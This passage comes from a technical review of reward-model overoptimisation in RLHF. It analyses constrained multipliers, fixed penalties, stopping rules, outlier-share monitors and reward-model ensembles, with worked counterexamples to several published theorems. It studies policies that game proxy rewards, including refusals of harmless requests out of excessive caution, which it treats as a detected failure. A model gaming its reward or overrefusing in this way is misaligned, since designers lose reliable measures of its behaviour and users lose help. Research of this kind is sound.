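2 × (latest gap) − (previous gap).

Suppose the intent score rises from 0.40 to 0.44 and then to 0.47. With a threshold of 0.48, the gaps are 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01. The ordinary rule raises the multiplier all three times. The anticipating rule uses 2 × 0.04 − 0.08 = 0 at the second update and 2 × 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.02 at the third. It stops raising the multiplier when the score is 0.44 and starts lowering it at 0.47, before the score reaches the threshold.

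Li and colleagues prove *last-iterate convergence* when both the policy and the multiplier updates use anticipation, meaning the final policy itself approaches the solution. Its distance from the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor ρ < 1 at each step. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, and at least one policy exceeds every threshold by some margin.

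The last assumption can hold for floors but not for exact targets. An exact target is a floor and a cap at the same value, and no policy can be above and below that value at once. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the version that did best in the dialogue experiment.

It also assumes that training can choose any distribution over responses. For a neural network, Li and colleagues prove only that the final policy reaches a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of this neighbourhood depends on the error in each update, multiplied by up to 2/(1 − ρ), which is 200 when ρ is 0.99. Longer training doesn't remove this error.

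Their test used Alpaca-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, with a helpfulness reward and a safety constraint. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The anticipating method met the safety constraint and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety. It therefore handles large steps better, but the ordinary method might do as well with smaller ones. The scores also came from the same two models that had guided training, so we can't tell from them whether either method avoided overoptimisation.

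### A fixed penalty instead of a multiplier

Another response to the swings is to stop adjusting the multiplier. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, train a chatbot to be helpful while keeping a harmfulness score C below a limit d. They maximise

average reward − λ × max(average C − d, 0),

with a fixed λ. The penalty is zero whenever the average harmfulness is within the limit. The same idea would work for a floor, with a penalty on any shortfall below the turning point.

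Their Theorem 4.1 states that the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where all rewards are between −R and R. The reasoning is that exceeding the limit can't be worth more than the reward it gains. But the reward can rise by as much as 2R, from −R to R, so λ needs to be at least 2R/ε.

For example, let R be 10 and ε be 0.1, so the theorem requires a λ of 100. Suppose one response has a reward of −10 and is exactly at the limit, while another has a reward of 10 and is 0.19 above it. Choosing the second response gains 20 points of reward and adds a penalty of 19. The best policy therefore exceeds the limit by 0.19, nearly twice what the theorem allows. Raising λ to 200 restores the guarantee.

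A fixed penalty has no multiplier that can oscillate, and the guarantee applies to a single policy rather than an average over the run. But that policy is the *best* one under the penalised objective, which training may not find. A very large λ also makes the objective hard to balance, because the penalty jumps from no effect to full effect at the limit. In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate λ by trial and error and don't use R.

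Human raters preferred the replies of Pandit and colleagues' model to those of Safe RLHF, an earlier method with an adjustable multiplier. Counting each tie as half a win, the model won 54% of comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. The researchers changed the harmfulness model as well as the penalty, so these results don't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

### One proxy score, many true rewards

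Even if training holds every score exactly at its threshold, the true reward can vary. In the earlier example with three actions, the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and the true rewards are 0, 2 and 1.5. Steepest ascent reaches its turning point at a proxy return of 1.67, where the true return is also 1.67. Other policies with the same proxy return have true returns as low as 1.25.

Suppose we treat 1.67 as an exact target. The exact-target version then chooses the policy that meets it with the lowest KL divergence from the starting policy. That policy picks the three actions with probabilities 0.06, 0.21 and 0.73, and its true return is 1.51. Although it meets the threshold exactly, its regret is 0.49, compared with 0.33 at the original turning point.

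The threshold is wrong for this method because a turning point depends on the path training takes. If we follow the policies that stay as close as possible to the starting one, the true return peaks at a proxy return of 1.83. Moskovitz and colleagues have a similar mismatch because they located the separate turning points without a KL term and then trained with one. Their tests with shifted thresholds suggest the error was small in that experiment, but it could be larger elsewhere.

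Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found a related problem when they tested the exact-target version on a larger model. They trained Alpaca-7B against reward models of three sizes, from 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, and used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. They set the threshold by training several times without a KL penalty and choosing the most conservative turning point they observed.

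The method kept the proxy reward close to the threshold, but the gold reward continued to change. Dai and colleagues conclude that a threshold on the proxy reward alone may not show when overoptimisation begins. Training was also unstable, and reply length varied more unpredictably than under any other method they tested.

Their other measurements suggest why the same proxy score can go with different gold rewards. They sorted the model's replies by whether the reward model's training data made every token plausible. When every token was plausible, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons across three runs, but for the remaining replies it agreed on only 58% to 62%. Two policies can therefore have the same average proxy score while one relies much more on replies that the reward model scores less accurately.

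This test was not entirely favourable to the method. Dai and colleagues were comparing it with their own alternative, which achieved the highest gold reward. They used a single reward, so the test left out the problem the method was designed to solve, which is balancing components. They also changed how it limits the multipliers. The original uses the tanh function, which flattens out near 1 and −1, so a multiplier whose weight has reached 0.99 updates about 50 times more slowly than one at zero. With relatively few training steps, this kept the multipliers high for too long, so Dai and colleagues replaced tanh with a simple cut-off at 1 and −1, but the instability remained.

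The convergence results for these training methods concern whether training meets the thresholds and finds the best policy according to the scores it was given. None of them bounds regret under the true reward when the proxy is wrong. In the three-action example, training would converge perfectly to a policy with a true return of 1.51.

A bound on true reward is possible under much stronger assumptions. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, consider a policy that serves one group of people while guaranteeing another group a minimum average reward. They estimate both groups' rewards from comparisons between responses. If the estimates are within ε₁ and ε₂ of the true rewards for every response, then after T updates of the multiplier,

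shortfall below the minimum ≤ ε₂ + (a constant) / (T + 1),

loss of true objective ≤ min(2ε₁, ε₁² / 2η) + R × ε₂.

η is the strength of the KL penalty in the objective, and R is an upper limit on the multiplier. Both bounds concern the true rewards, and the second compares the policy with the best one that satisfies the constraint. The errors ε₁ and ε₂ shrink as the number of comparisons grows. Designers can guarantee the minimum with high probability by raising the threshold by ε₂ during training, if some policy can meet the higher threshold.

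The guarantee assumes that the true rewards are weighted sums of known features of the prompt and response, that the reference policy can produce every response, and that the algorithm calculates averages over prompts and responses exactly. Latham and Moharrami acknowledge that exact calculation is a substantial assumption for open-ended text, and that more data may not eliminate the reward model's error if the model has the wrong form. Their threshold is a minimum that designers choose, not a turning point.

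## How much ground truth does it take to find the stopping point?

Designers who can collect some true evaluations, such as human ratings, can use them to look for the turning point directly. The number of ratings they need depends on how much a small error in the stopping point lowers the true reward.

### The cost of missing the peak

In 2022, Gao and colleagues fitted two simple formulas to the gold scores in their experiments. They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. With R as the gain in gold score since the start, and a and b as fitted constants:

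best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The turning point is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is a − 2bd, so the turning point is d = a/(2b) and the peak gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the turning point is d = exp(a/b − 1) and the peak gain is b exp(a/b − 1).

If optimisation stops at x times the turning point, the formulas imply that the share of the peak gain that remains is x(2 − x) for best-of-n sampling and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning.

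| Stopping point as a multiple of the best d | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 1.1 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |

For best-of-n sampling, stopping at a d 10% away from the optimum loses only 1% of the peak gain, but stopping at twice the optimal d, which is four times the optimal KL divergence, loses all of it.

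The reinforcement learning curve is flatter at its peak, but the peak is harder to locate because its position depends exponentially on a/b. For example, if the peak is at 100 nats, a/b is 3.3. Overestimating a/b by 10% moves the estimated peak to 194 nats, and stopping there loses 7% of the gain. For best-of-n sampling, the same error in a/b loses 1%.

### How many ratings does a fit need?

The best-of-n formula has two unknowns, a and b, so two exact measurements would determine it. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2, which puts the peak at d = 2.5, or roughly the best of 1,400 answers. A designer measures a gain of 0.8 at d = 1 (about the best of 6) and 1.05 at d = 1.5 (about the best of 25). Dividing each gain by d gives 0.8 and 0.7, two points on the straight line a − bd, from which the designer can calculate the peak.

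Real measurements are noisy. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 400 ratings has a standard error of 0.05. A second measurement that is too high by that amount moves the estimated peak from 2.5 to 3.5, and stopping there loses 16% of the gain.

Measuring beyond the peak is much more informative. If the second measurement is at d = 3, the same error moves the estimate only to 2.59 and reduces the gain by about 0.1%. But reaching d = 3 means choosing the best of about 22,000 answers, so this requires fewer ratings but more computation. In training, the equivalent is to continue past the peak, save versions of the model along the way and go back to the best one.

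Extrapolating can also work. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000. They doubt that the reinforcement learning formula holds near the start, where its slope is infinite, so very early measurements could be misleading.

In the same experiments, a stronger KL penalty made training settle at a lower KL divergence but did not change the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, and someone still had to find the peak by choosing the penalty's strength. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

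Similar curves appear when there is no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. They used GPT-4's judgements as the true score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, and a quadratic in d, the best-of-n shape, fitted about equally well. The table shows that the choice of formula matters most for a model far past the peak. Models that the penalty allowed to drift furthest did best after only a quarter of the training data, so evaluation has to start early.

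### Spending labels on a better proxy

Designers can also use true labels to retrain the reward model, which moves the turning point. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k).

Retraining therefore adds b d log k. If the formula held exactly, the new peak would be k times as far away and k times as high, so four rounds would quadruple the best possible gain. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round sum to the total distance. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

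Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter language model. In each round, a seven-billion-parameter gold reward model compared answers that the latest policy gave to 1,000 instructions, and a much smaller reward model learned from these comparisons. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

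Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. This gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first, which probably explains part of the improvement. But using only the latest comparisons also beat the first round, so fresh labels on the current policy's answers helped even without an increase in the number of labels.

Restarting each round from the original model gave the best results. Continuing from the previous round's policy, as the formula assumes, was much less reliable. An overoptimised policy was hard to repair, and the average gold score for continued policies stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Retraining the reward model therefore doesn't remove the need to stop each round in time.

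### Searching for several turning points at once

When a reward has several components, the designer has to find a combination of turning points. Moskovitz and colleagues tried two ways of searching for the thresholds used in their constrained training.

Their first method fits a polynomial surface of degree 10 to data from five training runs on each score alone. The highest point of this surface gave the joint thresholds for METEOR and intent. They ignored regions with little data because the polynomial could be unreliable there, a safeguard they describe as purely heuristic.

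The peak is the highest point on the fitted surface, and the training runs may not have reached it. The method also needs more data as the number of components grows. A polynomial of degree 10 has up to 66 coefficients with two components, 286 with three and 3,003 with five. A simpler polynomial would need fewer evaluations but might put the peak in the wrong place.

The second method searches during a single run, using the *Nelder–Mead* algorithm, which needs only the score at each point it tries. With two thresholds, it keeps three candidate pairs, which form a triangle:

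1. Train the model to reach each pair of thresholds, and measure the evaluation score there.
2. Replace the worst pair with its reflection on the other side of the remaining two.
3. If the new pair is the best so far, try going further in the same direction. If it is poor, try a point closer in.
4. If that fails too, shrink the triangle towards the best pair, and repeat.

Suppose the candidates for intent and METEOR are (0.40, 0.16), (0.44, 0.16) and (0.42, 0.20), and the first scores worst. The midpoint of the other two is (0.43, 0.18), so the reflected pair is (0.46, 0.20). If that pair scores best, the algorithm also tries (0.49, 0.22).

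Moskovitz and colleagues needed several adjustments to make this work. They started the triangle near the untrained model's scores, because random starting points often led to combinations the model couldn't reach. They limited each attempt to an eighth of the run. When the algorithm proposed thresholds within 5% of a pair already tried, they reused that pair's evaluation score. Their published pseudocode minimises a score, so anyone using it to maximise the evaluation score has to reverse the sign.

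The search took 256,000 training steps, while the ten surface-fitting runs and a final run at the chosen thresholds together took about 1.4 million. It performed well, though in one example it settled on a local peak instead of the highest one. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of achievable thresholds was small, so the starting triangle had a moderate chance of already containing a reasonable pair. They tested only two components and don't report how many true evaluations either method used, which would be the main expense if people did the judging.

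Both methods assume that the evaluation score depends only on the proxy scores. This assumption failed in Dai and colleagues' experiment, where the gold reward kept changing while the proxy stayed near its threshold. Reusing an old evaluation for a new policy is risky for the same reason.

### Buying a better proxy when the rule says stop

True labels can also make the angle rule less cautious. Karwowski and colleagues propose training until the rule's stopping condition is met, then using true labels to get a better proxy and a smaller bound on its angle to the true reward. Training then continues with the new proxy until the condition is met again.

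In the earlier example, the true rewards of actions A, B and C are 0, 2 and 1.5. With proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and a bound of 45°, training stops where its path meets the edge, at a true return of 1.67. Suppose the designer then obtains a proxy with rewards of 0, 1.8 and 1.5, which is only 5° from the true reward. The steepest path now leads along the edge to B, the best action, but the rule allows training to follow it only if the new bound is 8.9° or less. With a bound of 15°, the designer would need more labels before continuing, even though the new proxy already ranks the actions correctly.

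With this proposal, training provably ends at the best policy under the true reward if an *oracle* returns a better proxy and a valid bound each time, and the bounds shrink towards zero (Proposition 6).

The proposition is false as stated, because training can reach the proxy's optimum before the stopping rule triggers. Suppose the proxy rewards are 0, 0 and 1, at an angle of 74° to the true reward, and the oracle gives a valid bound of 75°. Steepest ascent goes straight from the centre of the triangle to C. This path gains the most proxy reward possible per unit of distance, so the rule allows the whole step. The proxy is at its maximum at C, so the algorithm ends there, with a regret of 0.5.

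To fix this, the algorithm should also consult the oracle when it reaches the proxy's optimum, and finish only when no available move could increase the return under any reward within the bound. The pseudocode also compares the wrong quantities when deciding whether to consult the oracle, and fails to recalculate the direction of training after receiving a better proxy. It could therefore request better proxies forever while trying to verify a step that lowers the true return.

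A bound estimated from a limited number of labels can be wrong. If ten successive bounds each have an independent 5% chance of being too small, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%.

### Which behaviour should people label?

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. When the task is a single choice, the cosine of the projected angle is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards when every action is equally likely. A designer can therefore draw actions uniformly at random, have people rate them and calculate the correlation between the ratings and the proxy scores. In tasks with many steps, the designer also has to remove the parts of each reward that can't affect how policies are ranked, which requires knowing how the environment responds to actions.

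For a language model, uniform sampling would mean rating mostly random strings of words. The correlation-based guarantee is more practical here because it uses ratings of the reference policy's outputs. If the correlation across 100 ratings is 0.8, the usual formula for roughly normal data gives a lower limit of 0.73 with 95% confidence. With the same correlation across 1,000 ratings, the limit is 0.78.

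That formula can be badly wrong when the proxy makes rare but serious errors. In an earlier example, the reference policy picks C only 0.2% of the time, and the proxy ranks C highest although it is by far the worst action. The real correlation is 0.83, but a random sample of 100 outputs has an 82% chance of not including C. The measured correlation would then be 1, because the proxy is exactly right about A and B. Using that value, the guarantee would wrongly imply that it is safe to train all the way to C, where the true return is −5. It takes about 1,500 random outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing C at least once.

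A better approach is to rate more of the outputs with the highest proxy scores, then give each of those ratings less weight when calculating the correlation. Optimisation favours these outputs, so errors in their proxy scores matter most. In this example, a few ratings of high-scoring outputs would expose the problem with C.

This still misses outputs that the reference policy almost never produces. Labelling the partly trained policy's outputs, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, can reveal some of them. The designer could then treat that policy as the new reference, re-estimate the correlation and calculate the guarantee from there.

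### Reusing one set of labels

For best-of-n sampling, one set of labels is enough to estimate the true reward at every n. Khalaf and colleagues use this in HedgeTune, an algorithm that sets how strongly to select among a model's answers without changing the model.

HedgeTune first collects proxy and true scores for a sample of the model's ordinary answers. It replaces each proxy score with its percentile u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n sampling picks an answer at percentile u with density n uⁿ⁻¹, so giving the labelled answers these weights predicts the average true reward for any n. If r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, the slope is zero when

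∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

Suppose r(u) = u − u²⁰/2, so the true reward rises until about the 89th percentile and then falls. The average true reward is 0.48 for a single answer, peaks at 0.75 for the best of 8 and falls to 0.57 for the best of 100.

The estimate needs more labels when n is larger, because the calculation relies on fewer of them. With M labels, it is about as precise as an estimate from M(2n − 1)/n² direct ratings of the selected answers. A thousand labels therefore give about the same precision as 234 direct ratings at n = 8, but only 20 at n = 100.

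HedgeTune can also tune two related methods. Soft best-of-n picks randomly among the n answers, favouring those with higher proxy scores. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers and keeps the best. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson matches the ideal trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence to within 0.007 nats. For a method that achieves this ideal trade-off, the selection should be strengthened until a higher proxy score no longer goes with a higher true reward among the answers it produces.

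The search relies on Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that the true reward changes direction at most once, but the theorem is false as stated. Suppose answers are ranked by proxy reward, and the true reward is 1 for those between the 50th and 99th percentiles and those above the 99.99th, and 0 for the rest. The average true reward rises to 0.93 for the best of 6, falls to 0.06 for the best of 400 and rises again to more than 0.99 for the best of 100,000.

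The conclusion does hold for best-of-n sampling if r(u) itself has at most one peak. Even then, a point of zero slope could be the lowest point if the true reward falls before it rises. A designer should therefore plot the whole estimated curve, which needs no extra labels.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading for only the top 5%. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen setting achieved a 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also tested reward models trained on up to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels deliberately corrupted. They could find the peak in true reward when selection eventually did harm, but if the proxy was always at odds with the true reward, the best choice was not to select at all.

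These experiments had far more ground truth than people could normally provide. The second used a dataset with gold scores for 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Designers can't use it to work out how few labels would be enough.

### Stopping when evaluations fall

Training changes the model, so designers usually have to evaluate each new version. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stopping rule for computing platforms that train many models at once. If a model's evaluation score falls twice in a row, the platform stops training it, keeps its best saved version and gives its processors to other jobs.

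The main test of the rule simulated 200 training jobs, 80% of which used RLHF. In 60% of these RLHF jobs, the evaluation score peaked 55% to 75% of the way through training and then fell. In the other 40%, it kept improving. By default, the platform evaluated RLHF models every 15% of training. The rule stopped 99.3% of the overoptimising runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were overoptimising.

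Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that the rule wrongly stopped about 2.3% of healthy RLHF runs. The 1.5% they report for these runs appears to also count jobs that did not use RLHF.

The frequency of evaluation made a large difference:

| Time between evaluations, as a share of training | Planned computation saved |
|---|---|
| 5% | 24.1% |
| 15% | 9.9% |
| 30% | 0.7% |

Evaluating every 30% of training gives scores at 30%, 60% and 90%, so a run that peaks between 55% and 75% has almost no chance of showing two falls in a row. With evaluations every 15%, the second fall usually comes at about 90%, so stopping then saves little training.

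Noise in the evaluation score makes the rule less reliable. If the score is the share of answers that raters approve of, and that share is close to half, a standard error of σ requires about 0.25/σ² ratings per evaluation.

| Standard error of each evaluation | Ratings per evaluation | Share of stopped runs that were overoptimising | Share of overoptimising runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 100% |
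| 0.03 | about 280 | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 91.3% | 88.9% |
| 0.12 | about 17 | 81.1% | 69.6% |

At a standard error of 0.03, six evaluations would take about 1,700 ratings per run. Evaluating every 5% of training would take more than 5,000.

False alarms make up a larger share of stops when overoptimisation is rare. When 80% of the RLHF runs overoptimised, 99.4% of the stopped runs were overoptimising, compared with 89.1% when only 20% overoptimised.

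Frequent evaluation also makes noise more likely to trigger the rule. If a model's true quality has levelled off and the errors are independent, two falls in a row will occur by chance in 52% of runs with six evaluations and about 97% of runs with twenty. Stopping a run that has levelled off does little harm, but the rule could also stop one that is still improving slowly. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many healthy runs the rule stopped with evaluations every 5%, so some of the 24.1% saving may have come from stopping those runs.

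The simulated task may also be easier than the real one, because each run either improves throughout or has one clear peak, and the errors in successive evaluations are independent. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay the rule on records of real training runs.

Designers who keep the version with the best evaluation score should rate it again before relying on that score. If ten versions are equally good and each evaluation has a standard error of 0.03, the highest score will be too high by about 0.05 on average. A new set of ratings for the chosen version removes this bias.

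## Can warning signs inside a training run replace ground truth?

Stopping a run when its true evaluations fall can take thousands of ratings. Some researchers have therefore looked for signs of overoptimisation that need no ratings during training. One sign is that a model's responses stop resembling those it produced before training. Another is that several reward models trained on the same comparisons begin to score the responses differently.

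### A reward model that keeps less information

A standard reward model can use anything about a response that helps predict which one labellers preferred. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, attribute much overoptimisation to features such as length, which go along with labellers' choices but are not what labellers care about. Their reward model, also called InfoRM, makes it costly to keep information about a response:

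1. An encoder, built from a language model, reads the prompt and the response. It produces a mean and a standard deviation for each number in a short list.
2. The model draws each number at random from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The resulting list is the response's *representation*.
3. A small network calculates the reward from the representation alone.

For each pair of responses, training maximises

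log(predicted probability of the labellers' choice) − β × (information cost),

where the information cost is the KL divergence of the encoder's distributions from a standard normal distribution, added up over both responses. The constant β sets how strongly training compresses the representation.

A number that always has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 adds no penalty, but it carries no information. If it has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for some response, the penalty is 2.3 nats, which becomes 0.23 after multiplying by a β of 0.1. Guessing between two responses gives an average loss of only 0.69, so a feature has to improve the predictions considerably to be worth keeping.

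Compression removes features that don't help to predict the labels. Response length often does help, so the objective alone can't separate what labellers value from what only correlates with it. Still, InfoRM seems to generalise somewhat better than a standard reward model. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, using the language model Llama 2 7B. Both were about 74% accurate on helpfulness comparisons like those they were trained on. On RewardBench, a benchmark of unfamiliar comparisons, InfoRM scored 68.7% and the standard model 64.9%. Policies trained with InfoRM also wrote shorter responses.

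### From clusters to outliers

The representation can also serve as a monitor. In *InfoRM*, Miao and colleagues found that overoptimisation went with the appearance of many responses far from those of the reference policy. They measured this with the *Cluster Separation Index*:

1. Group the trained policy's responses into clusters, according to their position in the representation.
2. For each cluster i, find the distance dᵢ from its centre to the nearest response by the reference policy.
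3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses nᵢ in the cluster, and add up the results:

index = the sum over i of nᵢ × dᵢ.

Suppose 90 of 100 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.1, and the other 10 form one at a distance of 3. The index is (90 × 0.1) + (10 × 3) = 39. If all 100 were in the nearer cluster, it would be 10. A rise in the index during training is the warning sign.

An index of 39 means little outside the run that produced it, because doubling either the number of sampled responses or the scale of the representation would roughly double the index.

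The 2025 paper replaces the index with a measure that has a standard scale. It uses the *Mahalanobis distance* of a response from the reference policy's responses:

D(s) = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)],

where s is the response's representation, μ is the average representation of the reference policy's responses, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If the numbers are uncorrelated, D counts standard deviations. For example, suppose the first number in the representation has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has one of 0.1. A response that differs from the average by 2 in the first number has a D of 2. One that differs by only 0.5 in the second number has a D of 5, because the reference policy hardly ever varies in that way.

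If the reference policy's representations are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each number in the list. (This is different from chi-squared divergence.) With 128 numbers, D is typically about 11.3, and it exceeds 13.0 for only 1% of the reference policy's responses. Miao and colleagues count any response beyond this 1% limit as an outlier. Their warning signal, the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP), is the share of the trained policy's responses that are outliers.

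This *outlier share* should start at about 1%, whatever the model or sample size. In practice the starting share is less certain, because Miao and colleagues first discard the reference responses furthest from the average to make the rest look more normally distributed. This makes the estimated spread too small, so more than 1% of the reference policy's own responses could count as outliers.

### Stopping on the outlier share

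Miao and colleagues used PPO to train four language models with seven or eight billion parameters. Half the prompts asked for help and half tested whether the model would avoid harm. With a standard reward model, the outlier share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. GPT-4's ratings of the responses fell late in training.

They then trained Llama 2 7B against a standard reward model, monitored its outlier share in InfoRM's representation, and stopped training when this signal indicated overoptimisation. GPT-4 judged the responses on two sets of prompts, AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful. On each set, the stopped model had a higher win rate than both a model trained to the end with the same reward model and a model trained with a KL penalty.

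This is direct evidence that the signal can improve a run. But Miao and colleagues don't state what outlier share triggered the stop or how close the stop was to the peak. Their other results for Llama 2 7B suggest that the choice of prompts also matters. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model to one trained with InfoRM, counting a tie as half a win.

| Training with a standard reward model | Anthropic-Helpful | AlpacaFarm | Anthropic-Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
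|---|---|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 27.7% | 30.3% | 22.0% | 21.1% |
| KL penalty | 22.8% | 37.4% | 46.8% | 42.5% |

The KL penalty helped a great deal on the two safety sets (the last two columns) but much less on AlpacaFarm, and on Anthropic-Helpful the penalised model did worse than the unpenalised one. The early-stopping experiment covered only AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful, where the KL penalty was easiest to beat. The safety prompts would have been a harder test, and Miao and colleagues found that models were more prone to overoptimisation on them.

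### Disagreement between reward models

The second sign is a widening gap between the scores of several reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The models give similar scores to responses like those in the comparisons, but the data doesn't force their scores to match on other responses. If a policy moves towards responses that only one model overrates, the gap widens. A stopping rule could end training when the average gap exceeds a threshold.

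The scores need adjusting before they can be compared across reward models. A reward model is trained only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all its scores for that prompt doesn't affect how well it fits the data. Suppose one model scores the reference policy's response 1 and a new response 2, while another scores them 5 and 6. Their scores for the new response differ by 4, but both place it 1 point above the reference response. Subtracting each model's score for the reference response removes this false disagreement.

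Most experiments use disagreement to lower the reward, not to stop training. *Worst-case optimisation* uses the lowest score in the ensemble. *Uncertainty-weighted optimisation* uses the average score minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the size of the penalty. The table compares the two methods on three responses, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Scores from three reward models | Average | Lowest score | Average minus penalty |
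|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Error in some models | 4.0, 3.0, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Error in all models | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

The average alone ranks the second response above the good answer. Both cautious methods correct this, but all three methods rank the last response first. Disagreement between the models can't reveal that error because they all make it.

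In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested these methods in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold reward model as the true reward. In best-of-n sampling, the two cautious methods almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, they reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

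Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, also from 2023. Ensembles beat single reward models, and they worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they were only fine-tuned separately. But policies still exploited some errors that all the members shared. Members trained on the same comparisons will tend to share any bias in that data, such as a preference for longer answers.

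Results from Miao and colleagues suggest that the value of disagreement also varies between language models. They trained policies with three kinds of ensemble and compared each with a policy trained with InfoRM. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the ensemble-trained policy on AlpacaFarm, again counting each tie as half a win.

| Language model | Average score | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
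|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 39.0% | 43.2% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.4% | 41.2% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.0% | 33.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.6% | 38.8% | 39.2% |

Both ways of penalising disagreement did better than the plain average for Llama 2 but worse for Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each model's result went the same way on the other three sets of prompts, so chance on one set is an unlikely explanation. Although a penalty is not a stopping rule, a rule based on the same disagreement might also stop some models at a useful point and others too early.

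### Where ground truth comes back in

The outlier share can be computed without true labels, but choosing it as a warning sign took many. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to mark individual responses as hacked or normal, then looked for a measure that separated the two groups. Outliers in InfoRM's representation matched the hacked responses, but outliers in a standard reward model's representation did not. Mahalanobis distance separated the groups, whereas ordinary distance and the angle between representations did not. Without GPT-4's labels, the researchers would have had no reason to prefer Mahalanobis distance in InfoRM's representation.

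GPT-4 marked a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. A fluent, relevant but false answer meets none of these criteria. The experiments therefore show that the signal detects these three familiar kinds of failure, as GPT-4 judges them. In *InfoRM*, the independent check was a seven-billion-parameter gold reward model that supplied the rankings for training the proxy and scored the policies.

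Distance from the reference policy also does not capture the direction of a change. Suppose each response is represented by 128 numbers, and training shifts every response in the same direction, changing nothing else. A shift of three of the reference policy's standard deviations raises the outlier share from 1% to about 4%, and a shift of six raises it to about 40%, whether the responses have become more helpful or merely longer. In the experiments, normal responses stayed close to the reference policy's, so the outliers were mostly bad. A method that improved a model much more could trigger the same warning.

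A theoretical argument still supports using the distance D. Suppose the learned reward and the true reward are both weighted sums of the numbers in the representation, and their weights differ by at most √B, measured in units set by Σ. The learned reward can then overstate a response's advantage over the reference average by at most √B × D. Training could stop when the gain in proxy reward no longer exceeded this possible error. But B depends on the true reward, so designers would have to justify it as they would an angle or a correlation.

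Miao and colleagues use this argument to justify a penalty on each response's Mahalanobis distance. They say this is equivalent to maximising the worst-case reward, but their proof swaps a minimum and an average, which makes the penalty more cautious than the worst case requires. The worst case for a policy depends on its *average* representation. For the reference policy, this is μ itself, so the possible error in its average gain is zero. Yet its individual responses are typically about 11.3 from μ, and the penalty applies to each of them.

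### Does a threshold transfer?

The outlier share involves two thresholds. The chi-squared distribution gives the cutoff for counting a response as an outlier, but the cutoff for how many outliers are too many doesn't come from any distribution.

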